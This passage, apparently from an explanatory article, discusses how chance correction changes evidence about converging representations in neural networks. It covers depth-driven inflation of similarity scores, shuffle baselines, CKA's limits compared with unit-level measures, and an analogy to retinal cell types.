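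The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances to produce a high score by accident.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer match the other's. They repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers, and count only similarity above what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained, even between images and text, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not.

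*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the need for correction but finds that convergence extends further. In its tests, the relations between inputs were similar across networks, both locally and across the whole collection. The more strictly the tests required distances between inputs to match, the weaker the agreement became. The networks were like two maps that connect the same towns by the same roads but draw the roads at different lengths.

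These corrections affect the evidence about architecture as well as universality. Sirikova and Chan's models vary in width, and they used CKA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one representation to fit another. The chance level of both measures rises with width. The two measures also disagreed substantially for 4 of the 21 pairs of models in a later part of the study. In the comparison of four language models, trained models were three to six times as similar as untrained ones on the neighbour-based measure, but this measure did not confirm the effect of architecture that CKA had suggested.

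Even a corrected score may miss how individual units respond, which is what a biologist would most want to know. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a small network that recognises handwritten digits. During training, the researchers added a penalty that pushed individual units to specialise in particular digits. They increased its weight from 0 to 50 and compared the resulting networks with the original. CKA and two related measures stayed above 0.93 up to a weight of 10, but a measure that compares the responses of individual units fell steadily, reaching 0.28 at a weight of 50.

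Measures such as CKA mostly reflect what a later stage could read from the whole layer, while ganglion cell types differ in what each cell responds to. A retina of cells that signal local contrast and a retina of specialised detectors might let the brain distinguish the same images. The two retinas could then have a high CKA score even though their cells had very little in common. A high CKA score between two networks therefore does not show that they share features in the way two species share a cell type.
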